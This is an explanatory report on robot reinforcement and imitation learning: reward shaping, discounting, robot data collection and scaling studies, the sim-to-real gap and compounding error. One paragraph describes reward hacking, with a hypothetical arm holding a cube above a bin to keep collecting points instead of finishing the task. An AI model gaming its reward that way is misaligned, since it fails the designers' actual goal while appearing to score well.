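# Reward design in robot reinforcement learning, and why data alone does not train a robot

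## How robots are trained and what a reward function is

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers train a program to control a robot instead of writing out its movements by hand. Most training takes one of two forms. In imitation learning, the program copies recordings of people doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the program tries the task many times, a rule called the reward function scores what the robot does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Writing that rule is called reward design. It is difficult because training optimises only the score, so any difference between what the score measures and what the designer wanted can affect the robot's behaviour.

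One example is a robot arm that has to move a cube from a table into a bin.

### The control loop

The arm works in a loop. Sensors read its joint angles, a camera photographs the table, a program picks a small movement, and the motors make it. In robosuite, a software toolkit for simulating robot arms, the loop runs 20 times a second by default, and an attempt at a task lasts 1,000 loops, or 50 seconds.

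The policy is the program that picks the robot's next movement. It is usually a neural network, and mathematically it is a function that takes in what the robot senses and outputs either the next movement or a probability for each possible movement, from which the computer draws one. Engineers decide what counts as a movement. In *Beyond Imitation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to put toy fruit and vegetables in a bowl. Their policy outputs seven numbers at each step: three to shift the hand, three to turn it, and one to open or close the gripper. Conventional software, not the policy, then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that will produce the shift.

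### Demonstrations and imitation learning

A demonstration is a recording of the sensor readings and movements during a task. People usually create one by teleoperation, steering the arm by remote control to pick up the cube and drop it in the bin while the computer logs the data.

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains what happens next. Training takes one moment from the recording and feeds the network the camera images and the robot's state at that moment. The network predicts the next movement. The computer compares the prediction with what the operator really did and adjusts the network to shrink the difference, then does the same for other moments in other recordings. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that minimises

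$$L = \text{average over recorded moments of } \ell\big(\pi(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot sensed at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the operator did, and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two movements are.

That formula has no term for the cube or the bin, so a policy can match the operator to within a few millimetres at nearly every step, score very well on $L$, and still close its gripper on air. The formula also does not distinguish a clean grasp from a fumble. The policy learns to imitate whatever is in the recordings, so the quality of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. Good demonstrations are hard to make. Potter notes that teleoperation occupies both a robot and a person, that the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

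### Reward, return and discounting

Reinforcement learning can start without any recordings. What it needs is a reward function, which gives a number $r_t$ to each moment of the robot's behaviour. The policy makes an attempt, the computer records it (a recorded attempt is a rollout), and the rewards along the way add up to the return. Later rewards usually count for less. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the standard definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

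$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and training looks for the policy with the highest return on average.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the arm gets a single reward of 1 when the cube lands in the bin. At 20 steps a second, a cube that lands after five seconds is 100 steps away, so the return at the start is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. If the cube lands after ten seconds, the return is about 0.13. Discounting therefore favours the quicker policy, although the reward function contains no term for speed. For a task that takes a minute, the return is only about six millionths, which is one reason designers set γ closer to 1 when tasks are long.

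A common family of training methods compares attempts by their return. These methods make the robot more likely to repeat movements from attempts with an above-average return and less likely to repeat movements from the rest.

### A sparse reward and a shaped one

The plainest reward function for the cube is this:

```
cube in the bin:   reward = 1
otherwise:         reward = 0
```

This is a sparse reward, meaning the robot receives it only when the task succeeds. Its main advantage is that it agrees with the task metric, the measure the designer will use to judge the finished policy. Here that metric is the share of attempts that end with the cube in the bin.

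A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else is slow to learn from because an untrained arm almost never succeeds. For example, random movement might bring the gripper to the cube in one attempt out of ten, one in fifty of those attempts might end in a grasp, and one grasp in a hundred might end with the gripper opening over the bin. The arm would then succeed once in 50,000 attempts. The other 49,999 would all have a return of zero, including the ones that nearly worked, so a method that learns by comparing attempts could not tell them apart. Even the one success is hard to learn from, because the single 1 at the end does not identify which of several hundred movements led to it. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports this problem on physical robots, where a reward of 0 or 1 gives little direction for exploring. *DenseReward* (2026) reports it in a simulated benchmark that gives a signal only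 at the end of an attempt, so most of the states along the way get no feedback.

A shaped reward adds points for partial progress:

```
cube in the bin:        reward = 1
cube lifted:            reward = 0.5 to 0.7, rising as it nears the bin
cube in the gripper:    reward = 0.35 to 0.5, rising as it goes up
otherwise:              reward = 0 to 0.1, rising as the gripper nears the cube
```

The reward values come from a robosuite task in which an arm moves groceries into bins. With these rewards, an attempt that gets closer to the cube scores higher than one that only waves the arm in the air, so training can begin on the first day.

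Somebody has to choose those numbers, and there is no standard set. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, which defines a similar task in another simulator, adds the rewards for its stages together, whereas robosuite takes the highest one. The reward for reaching is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. This is about 0.01 at half a metre, 0.54 at ten centimetres and 0.90 at two centimetres, so the arm gets very little guidance until it is close. A grasp adds 1, and moving the held cube toward the goal adds up to 1 more. Another term rewards keeping still once the cube is there, because ManiSkill counts an attempt as a success only if the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal and the arm has stopped moving. Success sets the total reward to 5.

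Small details outside the reward function can change what it encourages. In robosuite, an attempt runs for its full 50 seconds even after the arm succeeds, so a cube in the bin keeps earning 1 point at every step and the arm does best by finishing the task. If the attempt ended at the first success, an arm could collect hundreds of points by holding the cube above the bin until time ran out, far more than it would get by letting go. This could lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward while failing at what the designer intended.

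Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Shi and colleagues call one of their rewards sparse, although it gives 0.2 for grasping the object before the 1 for placing it. By the definition above, it is a shaped reward with few steps. Ibrahim and colleagues at one point define shaping as a change to the reward that speeds learning "without altering the optimal policy". Rewards built like robosuite's or ManiSkill's are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. This report uses "shaped" for any reward with added points for partial progress.

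Demonstrations and rewards also work together. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. They failed with a sparse reward, and when they used a shaped reward, training took 50 hours and the robot's technique was awkward. When they added 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the hammering looked better. The demonstrations gave the policy enough skill to succeed occasionally, and the reward could then reinforce those successes.

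### Simulators, the sim-to-real gap and large models

Making 50,000 attempts with a physical arm would be tedious, since someone would have to put the cube back after each one. So much of the practice happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm and the cube would move. Understanding AI reports that the company Figure taught its humanoid robot to walk this way, over millions of simulated attempts, and got years' worth of experience in a few hours. A simulator also makes rewards easy to compute. ManiSkill's code reads the cube's position directly from the simulator's memory, but no such reading is available on a physical table. According to a comment in the same code, people with real arms sometimes detect a grasp by checking whether the gripper can close fully. Otherwise a designer has to add sensors or train a reward model, a network that scores the robot's behaviour in place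 of a hand-written rule.

Policies that work in a simulator often fail on real robots because the simulator differs from the real world, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) argues that simulators do well with flying and walking, but that gripping depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure or model accurately, and that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 6.3% of its attempts on the physical arm, against 81.3% for one whose training also used real demonstrations throughout. They had not tried to match textures or lighting, so the 6.3% is the result for a rough simulator. According to Understanding AI, a group at the Allen Institute for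 AI had more success by training a policy across 94,200 varied simulated environments. The policy could put a real apple on a real plate, but the group left cloth, food and tight-fitting parts as open problems.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cube in the bin" and the robot's joint readings, and output movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that developers build most of such a network from a model already trained on images and text. These networks are slow because they are large. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts one pass at 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint motors need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The common solution is to output a chunk of movements covering the next half-second to two seconds, so that the arm can carry out one chunk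 while the network computes another. However, the policy does not respond to new camera images during a chunk, so if someone nudges the bin, the arm keeps moving toward where the bin was.

### What "data alone is not enough" can mean

Roboticists often say that data alone will not produce a working robot, and they mean at least two different things by it.

One claim is that recorded demonstrations are not enough, and that the robot must also try the task and learn from the results. Shi and colleagues tested this on their bowl task. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 4 of 64 attempts after training on a few dozen real demonstrations. Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations raised that to 15, and adding practice in simulation against a reward raised it to 37. A stronger model, π0.5, succeeded in 46, 44 and 52 attempts after the same three stages. The gain from practice is hard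 to doubt for OpenVLA, but for π0.5 it is eight attempts out of 64, with one trained policy per condition, and could be partly luck.

The other claim, made by Goldberg, is that learning of any kind, including practice, is not enough unless it is combined with parts that people designed, such as a motion planner that computes a collision-free path or a limit on speed and force. He points to Waymo's robot taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, and says both combine learned models with conventional engineering. Engineers can test, repair or replace one module without touching the others, which is much harder with a single large network. Goldberg expects learned methods to win eventually, but his argument is about how to get useful robots into service in the next few years. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists on this point, with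 some betting on more data and others on engineering.

Someone can consistently accept either claim and reject the other. An engineer who trains one big network by trial and error, with no planner, accepts the claim about practice but not the one about engineering. A factory that combines a cloned grasping policy with a motion planner, and never computes a reward, relies on engineering instead.

The word "data" is also ambiguous, because a robot that practises makes recordings too. Every rollout produces data, as does every parcel that an Ambi machine sorts, and Goldberg plans for working robots to collect the data that general-purpose robots will need. If all of that counts, "data alone" rules out almost nothing. In what follows, "data alone" means recorded examples, without practice against a reward and without engineered components. Few physical arms strictly meet this definition, since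 even Shi and colleagues' policy relies on conventional software to turn its seven numbers into joint angles. Robots differ in how much of the work such software does.

The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own limits. Counts of recorded hours can show how much robot data exists, and scaling experiments can show how quickly policies improve with more of it, but a trend on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Theorems about copying or about rewards are certain only under their assumptions, which a physical robot may not satisfy. In simulation, researchers can change a single term of a reward and rerun the training as often as they like, but the results may not transfer to a physical robot because of the sim-to-real gap. Studies of the people who write rewards can trace a mistake to its source, but not show how often such mistakes reach a working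 robot. Trials on physical robots measure real performance directly, but often with only a few dozen attempts, as in the bowl task. Robots at work produce by far the largest numbers, but the companies that own them decide which ones to publish.

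## How much robot data exists and what more of it buys

Nobody has a collection of robot recordings comparable to the text on the internet. In 2025 Goldberg called this shortage the "100,000-year data gap". One person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, according to an estimate he took from a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings, and a fleet of robots and operators had taken just under a year to make it. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a ChatGPT-sized robot dataset would be ready in 100,000 years. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

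### The arithmetic behind the 100,000 years

The reading time is easy to reproduce. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Potter puts the training sets of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. For 20 trillion tokens and a reader who never sleeps, the sum is

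$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}}{1.3 \times 300 \times 60 \times 8{,}766} \approx 97{,}500 \text{ years}$$

where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. The result depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-3, which learned from about 300 billion tokens in 2020, would take the same reader under 1,500 years. The whole stock of good, accessible text, which Potter gives as about 300 trillion tokens, would take nearly 1.5 million.

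According to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot recordings in a year to train its first general model, π0. That is 1.1 years of continuous movement, which fits Goldberg's figure.

There is no agreed way to convert hours of robot movement into hours of reading, and no good reason to think the two are worth the same to a learning program, as dividing one number by the other assumes. An hour of reading is about 23,000 tokens. A typical two-armed robot acts 30 times a second on 14 joint readings and three camera images, so an hour of its work contains 1.5 million joint readings and 324,000 images. By that count, the robot's hour contains far more data. But each image is almost identical to the one before, and the fiftieth folded towel looks much like the forty-ninth, whereas text conveys a lot in few symbols.

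The estimate also leaves out how much data a robot needs. A policy built on a model that has already learned from web images and text does not have to learn what a towel is from robot recordings. Collection has also sped up. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, that it was adding over 10,000 hours a week, roughly as much as the year of data in Goldberg's estimate. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,700 years to collect. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven. The 100,000-year figure is therefore a poor guide to when robots will be ready, though it fairly describes the gap between the two stocks of data in 2025.

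### Counting the hours

The largest open collection of teleoperated recordings is ABC-130K, which Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released with *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. It has 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, from folding paper planes to getting a credit card out of a wallet, all made on a two-armed station that costs about $8,000. The table compares it with other collections. The figures come from Allshire and colleagues; *MM-ABC* (2026), which pooled and cleaned twelve datasets; *MolmoB0T* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its simulated environments; and the sources above.

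| Collection | Hours | What made the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | One type of robot arm, in 564 places |
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000 | 22 types of robot, pooled from many laboratories |
| AgiBot-World | 2,976 | A two-armed robot costing about $30,000 |
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | A two-armed station costing about $8,000 |
| MM-ABC's pooled set | 5,166 | 17 types of robot |
| Physical Intelligence's set for π0 | about 10,000 | Robots |
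| MolmoBot-Data | 5,704 | Simulated robots |
| Generalist's set for GEN-0 | 270,000 | Devices worn by people |
| Generalist's set for GEN-1 | over 500,000 | Devices worn by people |

These rows overlap, because the pooled sets draw on smaller ones, so adding them up would count some hours twice.

Unlike the rest, the last two rows count recordings of people working with their hands. Generalist's 2025 announcement did mention "data collection devices and robots", but when the company introduced GEN-1 in April 2026, it said that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had trained without any robot data, on recordings from cheap wearable devices on people. Half a million hours is about 57 years, but comparing that with Goldberg's one year does not show that the gap has shrunk fifty-fold. The largest open set of robot recordings is still about five months long.

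### What each way of recording captures and loses

Teleoperation records what the policy will later have to produce, which is this robot's movements seen through its own cameras, but it is slow. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), two operators steered a humanoid robot through carrying a tool. All 20 attempts succeeded, at an average of 72 seconds each, while the same people needed 4 seconds by hand. *Duet* (2026) taught pairs of robots to work together. Counting all the time spent collecting data, teleoperation took 228 seconds per usable recording, and having people do the task with their own hands was 5.4 times faster. Teleoperated robots also move more slowly and less smoothly than a person would, which Generalist blames on missing touch, control delays and poor visibility, and a policy that copies the recordings copies these flaws too.

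There is also no agreed test of the quality of a teleoperated recording, according to *PUPPET* (2026), which describes a system for collecting them. Its designers had to write their own rules, one of which is to review a recording if more than half of a required data stream is missing or if the timestamps jump by more than a second. Because each laboratory sets its own threshold, an hour of data may not be equally useful across datasets.

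Wearable and hand-held devices let people record training data without a robot. A person might carry a robot's gripper as a hand tool, or wear a glove or an exoskeleton that, as Understanding AI describes it, forces the wearer to move in a robot-like way. The equipment is cheap and can be used anywhere, but it cannot record how far the robot's arm reaches, how its motors lag, or where its elbow would hit the table. Some recordings also fail because the software that works out the device's path through the room can lose track where there is little visual texture. One group that used a hand-held gripper kept about 90% of its recordings. A policy trained this way still has to adapt to the robot's body, which in GEN-1's case took about an hour of robot data per task.

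Ordinary video of people is the cheapest and by far the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it. In May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps. But video contains no motor commands, so software has to estimate the three-dimensional path of each finger from a flat image. Goldberg considers the results too noisy for robot learning and expects no solution in the foreseeable future. There are signs that large models can use such video anyway. Physical Intelligence wrote in December 2025 that its models begin to transfer skills from human video to robots as they scale up.

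Robots already doing paid work could in principle supply accurate data at little extra cost. Goldberg points out that factories save little of this data, partly because a welding arm that repeats one movement all day produces data too repetitive to learn from. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a chicken-and-egg problem to Understanding AI, in which a robot must be useful before anyone will deploy it but needs data from deployment to become useful. Fleets with one narrow job, such as the parcel sorters Goldberg helped build, can get around this problem.

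### Simulated practice and the sim-to-real gap

A simulator can produce recordings with no person involved. *MolmoB0T* is the largest test so far of whether such recordings are enough on their own. Its software picks a virtual house, adds objects, and randomly varies the lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions. A conventional motion planner, which is given the exact position of everything in the scene, chooses a grasp, checks that the arm can reach it without a collision, and carries out the task. The software discards failed attempts. In each hour of running on 100 graphics processors, it produced 88 hours of robot experience, at $2 to $5 per hour of data. The finished set has 1.7 million recordings, or 5,704 hours, across 94,200 environments.

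The group trained policies only on simulated recordings and tested the best one on a real arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, where it had to put objects such as a banana, a mug or a roll of tape into containers. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts, compared with 39.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which was trained on over 10,000 hours of real data. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to pick up and place rigid objects without seeing a real one. The evidence that simulated data beats real data is weaker, because a network of π0's design trained on the same simulated recordings reached only 46.5%, so a good part of the lead came from the best policy's newer network.

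The results for doors were worse. A policy trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but on a real mobile robot it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2. Hardware faults contributed, and nine trials are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, pulling a door open requires holding the handle firmly while the whole robot moves backwards, which is harder to simulate than lifting an apple.

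Random variation is less likely to help with the soft materials and tight-fitting parts that the group left as open problems. It works when one movement suits the whole range of conditions. For example, a firm grip on an apple holds even if the skin is a bit more or less slippery than the simulator assumes. But when a peg catches on the rim of its hole, the right correction depends on where the two edges touch and how they rub, which change from moment to moment. According to Understanding AI, imperfect simulation of friction was one reason the robot in the 2017 hammering experiment learned a grip that probably would not have worked in reality. With cloth, the simulator must also accurately model the changing shape of the whole sheet.

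Roboticists disagree about how far varied simulations can close this gap. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute project, and Pathak both expect a policy trained in enough different simulated worlds to work in the real one. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

Simulators may already be good enough for comparing policies, which is less demanding than training them. Allshire and colleagues tested each of twelve saved versions of their policies in a simulator and on real arms, with 50 trials per task. The tasks were throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a rack and turning mugs upright. Success in the simulator and on the real arms had a correlation of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. All three tasks use rigid objects, so the result does not carry over to soft items such as laundry.

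### How performance grows with data

The total hours of robot data do not show how much another hour would improve a policy. The most careful measurement of this on physical robots is still *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers used hand-held grippers to record two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, 120 in each of 32 places with one object, and 120 in each of 32 places with a different object in every place. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or object-place pairs, and on different shares of the demonstrations. They then tested each policy on objects or in places that were not in its training data. Testers did not choose which policy ran next. They scored each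 step of the task from 0 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the total so that 1 was perfect. The study used over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot attempts.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

$$1 - \text{score} = \beta N^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of places, objects or place-and-object pairs in the training data, β is a constant, and α is a negative number that determines how fast the shortfall shrinks. Under a power law, each doubling of $N$ removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. With 32 pairs, the mouse task reached a score of 0.93, and the researchers calculated that 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs.

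Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 total demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. The researchers then tried this approach on two new tasks. Four people spent an afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, and the resulting policies folded towels in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%, again in places not included in the training data.

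For a single simple task, then, a few days of well-planned recording can produce results that no number of repetitions in one laboratory would. It is less certain how far the curve extends, because the fit rests on six points and nobody has collected the 1,191 pairs to check the prediction. The formula also has no floor, which implies that enough variety would eventually remove every failure, even those caused by a weak gripper or a blurred camera. The researchers say that six points were too few to support a formula with a floor. Each policy knew only one task, so the experiment does not show how many tasks a general-purpose robot would need to be trained on.

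*MolmoB0T* found something different. With the number of simulated demonstrations held at 50,000, varying the number of houses made little difference to how well the arm picked things up, in simulation or in reality. Adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real arm, while adding demonstrations helped in both. The two studies do not directly contradict each other. A simulated house has several rooms, and the software changes the lighting and textures for every recording, so even the smallest set of houses may have had more visual variety than 32 real places. The researchers say they would need to test fewer houses to be sure. Each real-world result also rests on only 30 attempts. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that new places always help more than new demonstrations, since new data helps by adding variety that the policy does not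 already have.

More hours also helped when the data covered a mix of tasks. Allshire and colleagues trained policies for four fiddly tasks, such as putting the cap on a pen. Some policies started from scratch, and others were first trained on broad data, a step called pretraining. The pretraining data was either the 3,500 hours of ABC-130K or a private set of 7,000 hours. More pretraining data gave a better policy on all four tasks. The 7,000 hours came from a different collection, though, so the variety of the data may have changed along with the amount.

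### Prediction error is not task success

Generalist has by far the most data, and its GEN-0 announcement had the boldest claim, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company pretrained models on different amounts of its 270,000 hours, then gave each one further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. The error followed

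$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the amount of pretraining data and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Size mattered too. Models with 1 billion adjustable numbers stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 or 7 billion went on learning.

Here $L$ measures the error in predicting movements, like the loss in behaviour cloning, so a low $L$ does not guarantee that the clothes end up on the hanger.

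Researchers disagree about how closely prediction error tracks task success. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the error on held-out recordings often did not track real performance, so the researchers measured performance with 15,000 robot attempts. Allshire and colleagues found that this error did track success across their policies. But a closely related measure, the training loss computed on held-out recordings, did not, and for one policy it rose while the robot was getting better. They use such measures for small design decisions and warn that these measures cannot reliably predict success rates or show how a policy fails.

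Generalist published one graph of success on real robots, from blind comparisons. When each model had 5.6 hours of recordings of the task itself, more pretraining raised the average success rate. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining with over 550 hours of task recordings. These results support the direction of the curves, but a power law in prediction error cannot be converted into a success rate.

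### From 64% to 99%

GEN-1 came five months later, with nearly twice the data. Generalist gives success rates for three tasks, after about an hour of robot data for each:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

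Press coverage, including The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), focused on the rise from 64% to 99%, but that rise is weak evidence about the effect of data. Between the two models, Generalist also added computing power, changed its pretraining and later training, introduced reinforcement learning and a form of human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Any of these could account for much of the gain, and the company has not published results for a version of GEN-1 with one of them removed. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence because it compares the same design with and without pretraining. Pretraining on hundreds of thousands of hours of human hand movements, recorded without a robot, more than tripled the robot's success rate.

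Generalist chose the three tasks, and it acknowledges that others it has tried do not reach 99% and that some jobs need a higher success rate. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at 99% a robot working without a break would spoil about three boxes an hour.

The horizontal axis of these curves measures only the amount of data, so they can't show whether more demonstrations are the most efficient way to remove the last failures. Finding out would require comparing an extra hour of recorded demonstrations with an extra hour of practice on the same robot.

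### What makes a recording useful

In its GEN-0 announcement, Generalist concluded that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the evidence it published is weak. It compared eight pretraining sets from different suppliers, and on each group of tasks the best and worst differed by less than 5% in prediction error. A more telling result is that mixing two kinds of recording from the same supplier gave a higher error than using either kind alone.

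Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), at Physical Intelligence, ran a cleaner test of diversity for their model *π0.7*. They trained one version without the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the varied data did clearly worse on short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded.

Variety in the wrong place can leave a dataset with a hidden flaw. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action model without ever giving it the written instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the same model with instructions managed 47.8%. The recordings showed many kitchens, but each scene suggested only one job, so a model that saw a can and an open drawer could guess what to do. In the notation of information theory,

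$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Once the scene $v$ is known, the information shared by the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If each scene in the data comes with only one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and the model cannot learn from the data to connect words with movements.

The flaw appears when a scene allows more than one task. On a test where the same bowl could go in a drawer or on a stove, the model without instructions fell to 9.8%, while the model with them scored 97.4%. Lian and colleagues also trained a version without instructions on real recordings from varied places. Its training error was 0.13, not far from the full model's 0.08, yet it almost never succeeded in unfamiliar simulated scenes, where a model of the same design with instructions reached 55.2%. The 44.6% shows that ordinary models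 could have ignored instructions with little loss in score, but not that they did. The direct remedy is to record several tasks in the same scene. Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective to favour actions from which the instruction can be inferred, which raised the 55.2% to 66.5% with no new data.

Other labels can make poor recordings useful. Engineers usually spend a lot of effort throwing out clumsy recordings, because behaviour cloning would copy them too. Ai and colleagues kept them and added labels for how long the attempt took, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point in the recording. The policy learns what behaviour goes with each score. When the engineers deploy the robot, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time.

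They tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed and trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, each time with and without the notes, for a total of eight models. With the notes, each addition of lower-ranked recordings improved the policy, even though it lowered the average quality of the data. Without the notes, adding those recordings could make the policy worse. The same recordings can therefore help or harm a policy depending on how they are labeled, which a count of hours does not measure.

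Much of *π0.7*'s extra data came from robots running earlier policies, including specialists that Physical Intelligence had trained by reinforcement learning. π0.7 learned by imitation and roughly matched those specialists on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Some of the skill in the recordings came from practice against a reward, so this is not quite "data alone" in the sense used here. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that with a dataset this large they can no longer be sure which tasks are new to the model. On tasks they believe it had not seen, it usually succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

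Consistent demonstrations matter most when a task is delicate. Allshire and colleagues' pretrained policy could not fold a cardboard box. Operators tend to fold boxes in different ways, and a policy that tries to fit all of them may fit none. The group recorded ten more hours of demonstrations under a strict procedure, which raised performance to 24%. The policy had learned the sequence of folds but could not make the small adjustments needed when a flap moved out of place, because the demonstrations contained few of them. Small errors lead a policy trained by imitation into situations that its demonstrators never encountered.

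So the group let the robot work and had a person take over by remote control whenever it started to struggle. Each round took at most about an hour and a half. People supplied around 30% of the recording in the first round and 15% in the second. The finished policy could fold the box and close its lid. *MolmoB0T*'s motion planner produces similar examples of recovery automatically because it retries when the robot drops an object, and training gives those retries three times the normal weight.

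Corrections also have to be mixed with other data. Allshire and colleagues found that training on the corrections alone made their policy worse. They attribute this partly to the policy picking up on differences between the two recording settings that were unrelated to the cardboard, since they had recorded the original folding demonstrations inside a cage and the corrections without one. They got the best results by drawing 80% of each round's training data from earlier recordings, 10% from the corrections and 10% from the rest of the attempts in which those corrections were made.

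## What theory shows about copying demonstrations

The problem Allshire and colleagues encountered in box folding is called compounding error, and roboticists have known about it since the late 1980s. Theorists have since worked out how fast these errors can grow and which remedies can stop them, though each result holds only for systems that meet its assumptions.

### How a small error grows

Suppose an operator has recorded a hundred demonstrations of lowering a gripper straight onto a cube. A policy trained on them is accurate to about two millimetres on images like those in the recordings. On its first step it moves two millimetres too far left. The next camera image is slightly different from anything in the training data, so the next movement is a little less accurate, perhaps three millimetres off. After a second or two the gripper is several centimetres to one side, and its camera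 shows the cube from an angle that appears in none of the recordings.

Training does not control what the policy does in situations missing from the recordings, because the behaviour cloning loss averages only over recorded moments. An operator who drifted left would steer back to the right, but skilled operators rarely drift, so their recordings contain few examples of this correction.

Photo classifiers don't have this problem because their mistakes don't affect which photo comes next, whereas a robot's movements determine what its camera records.

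### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. If the task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, π is the copy and π* is the expert.

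At 20 steps a second, a 25-second attempt has $T = 500$ steps. With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy would lose an average of $T\varepsilon = 0.5$ points per attempt if each mistake lost one point and had no further effect. The bound allows a loss of 250 points. A policy can lose that much if it makes all its mistakes on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps then means a 50% chance of a wrong first move, and if a wrong first move loses a point at every step, the expected loss is $0.5 \times 500 = 250$ points.

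Mistakes that are spread evenly do less damage, but still far more than 0.5 points. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the example of a program that predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. An error carries forward until another error happens to cancel it, and the expected number of wrong outputs is

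$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With the same numbers, that is about 92 wrong outputs out of 500.

The quadratic bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how the policy behaves after it leaves the expert's states. Some problems do reach the bound, but on many tasks a one-centimetre error is harmless. The bound also counts each action as either right or wrong, which suits a game controller with a few buttons but not a robot arm. The arm's movement always differs from the operator's by some fraction of a millimetre, so strictly speaking ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

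### Corrections on the robot's own states

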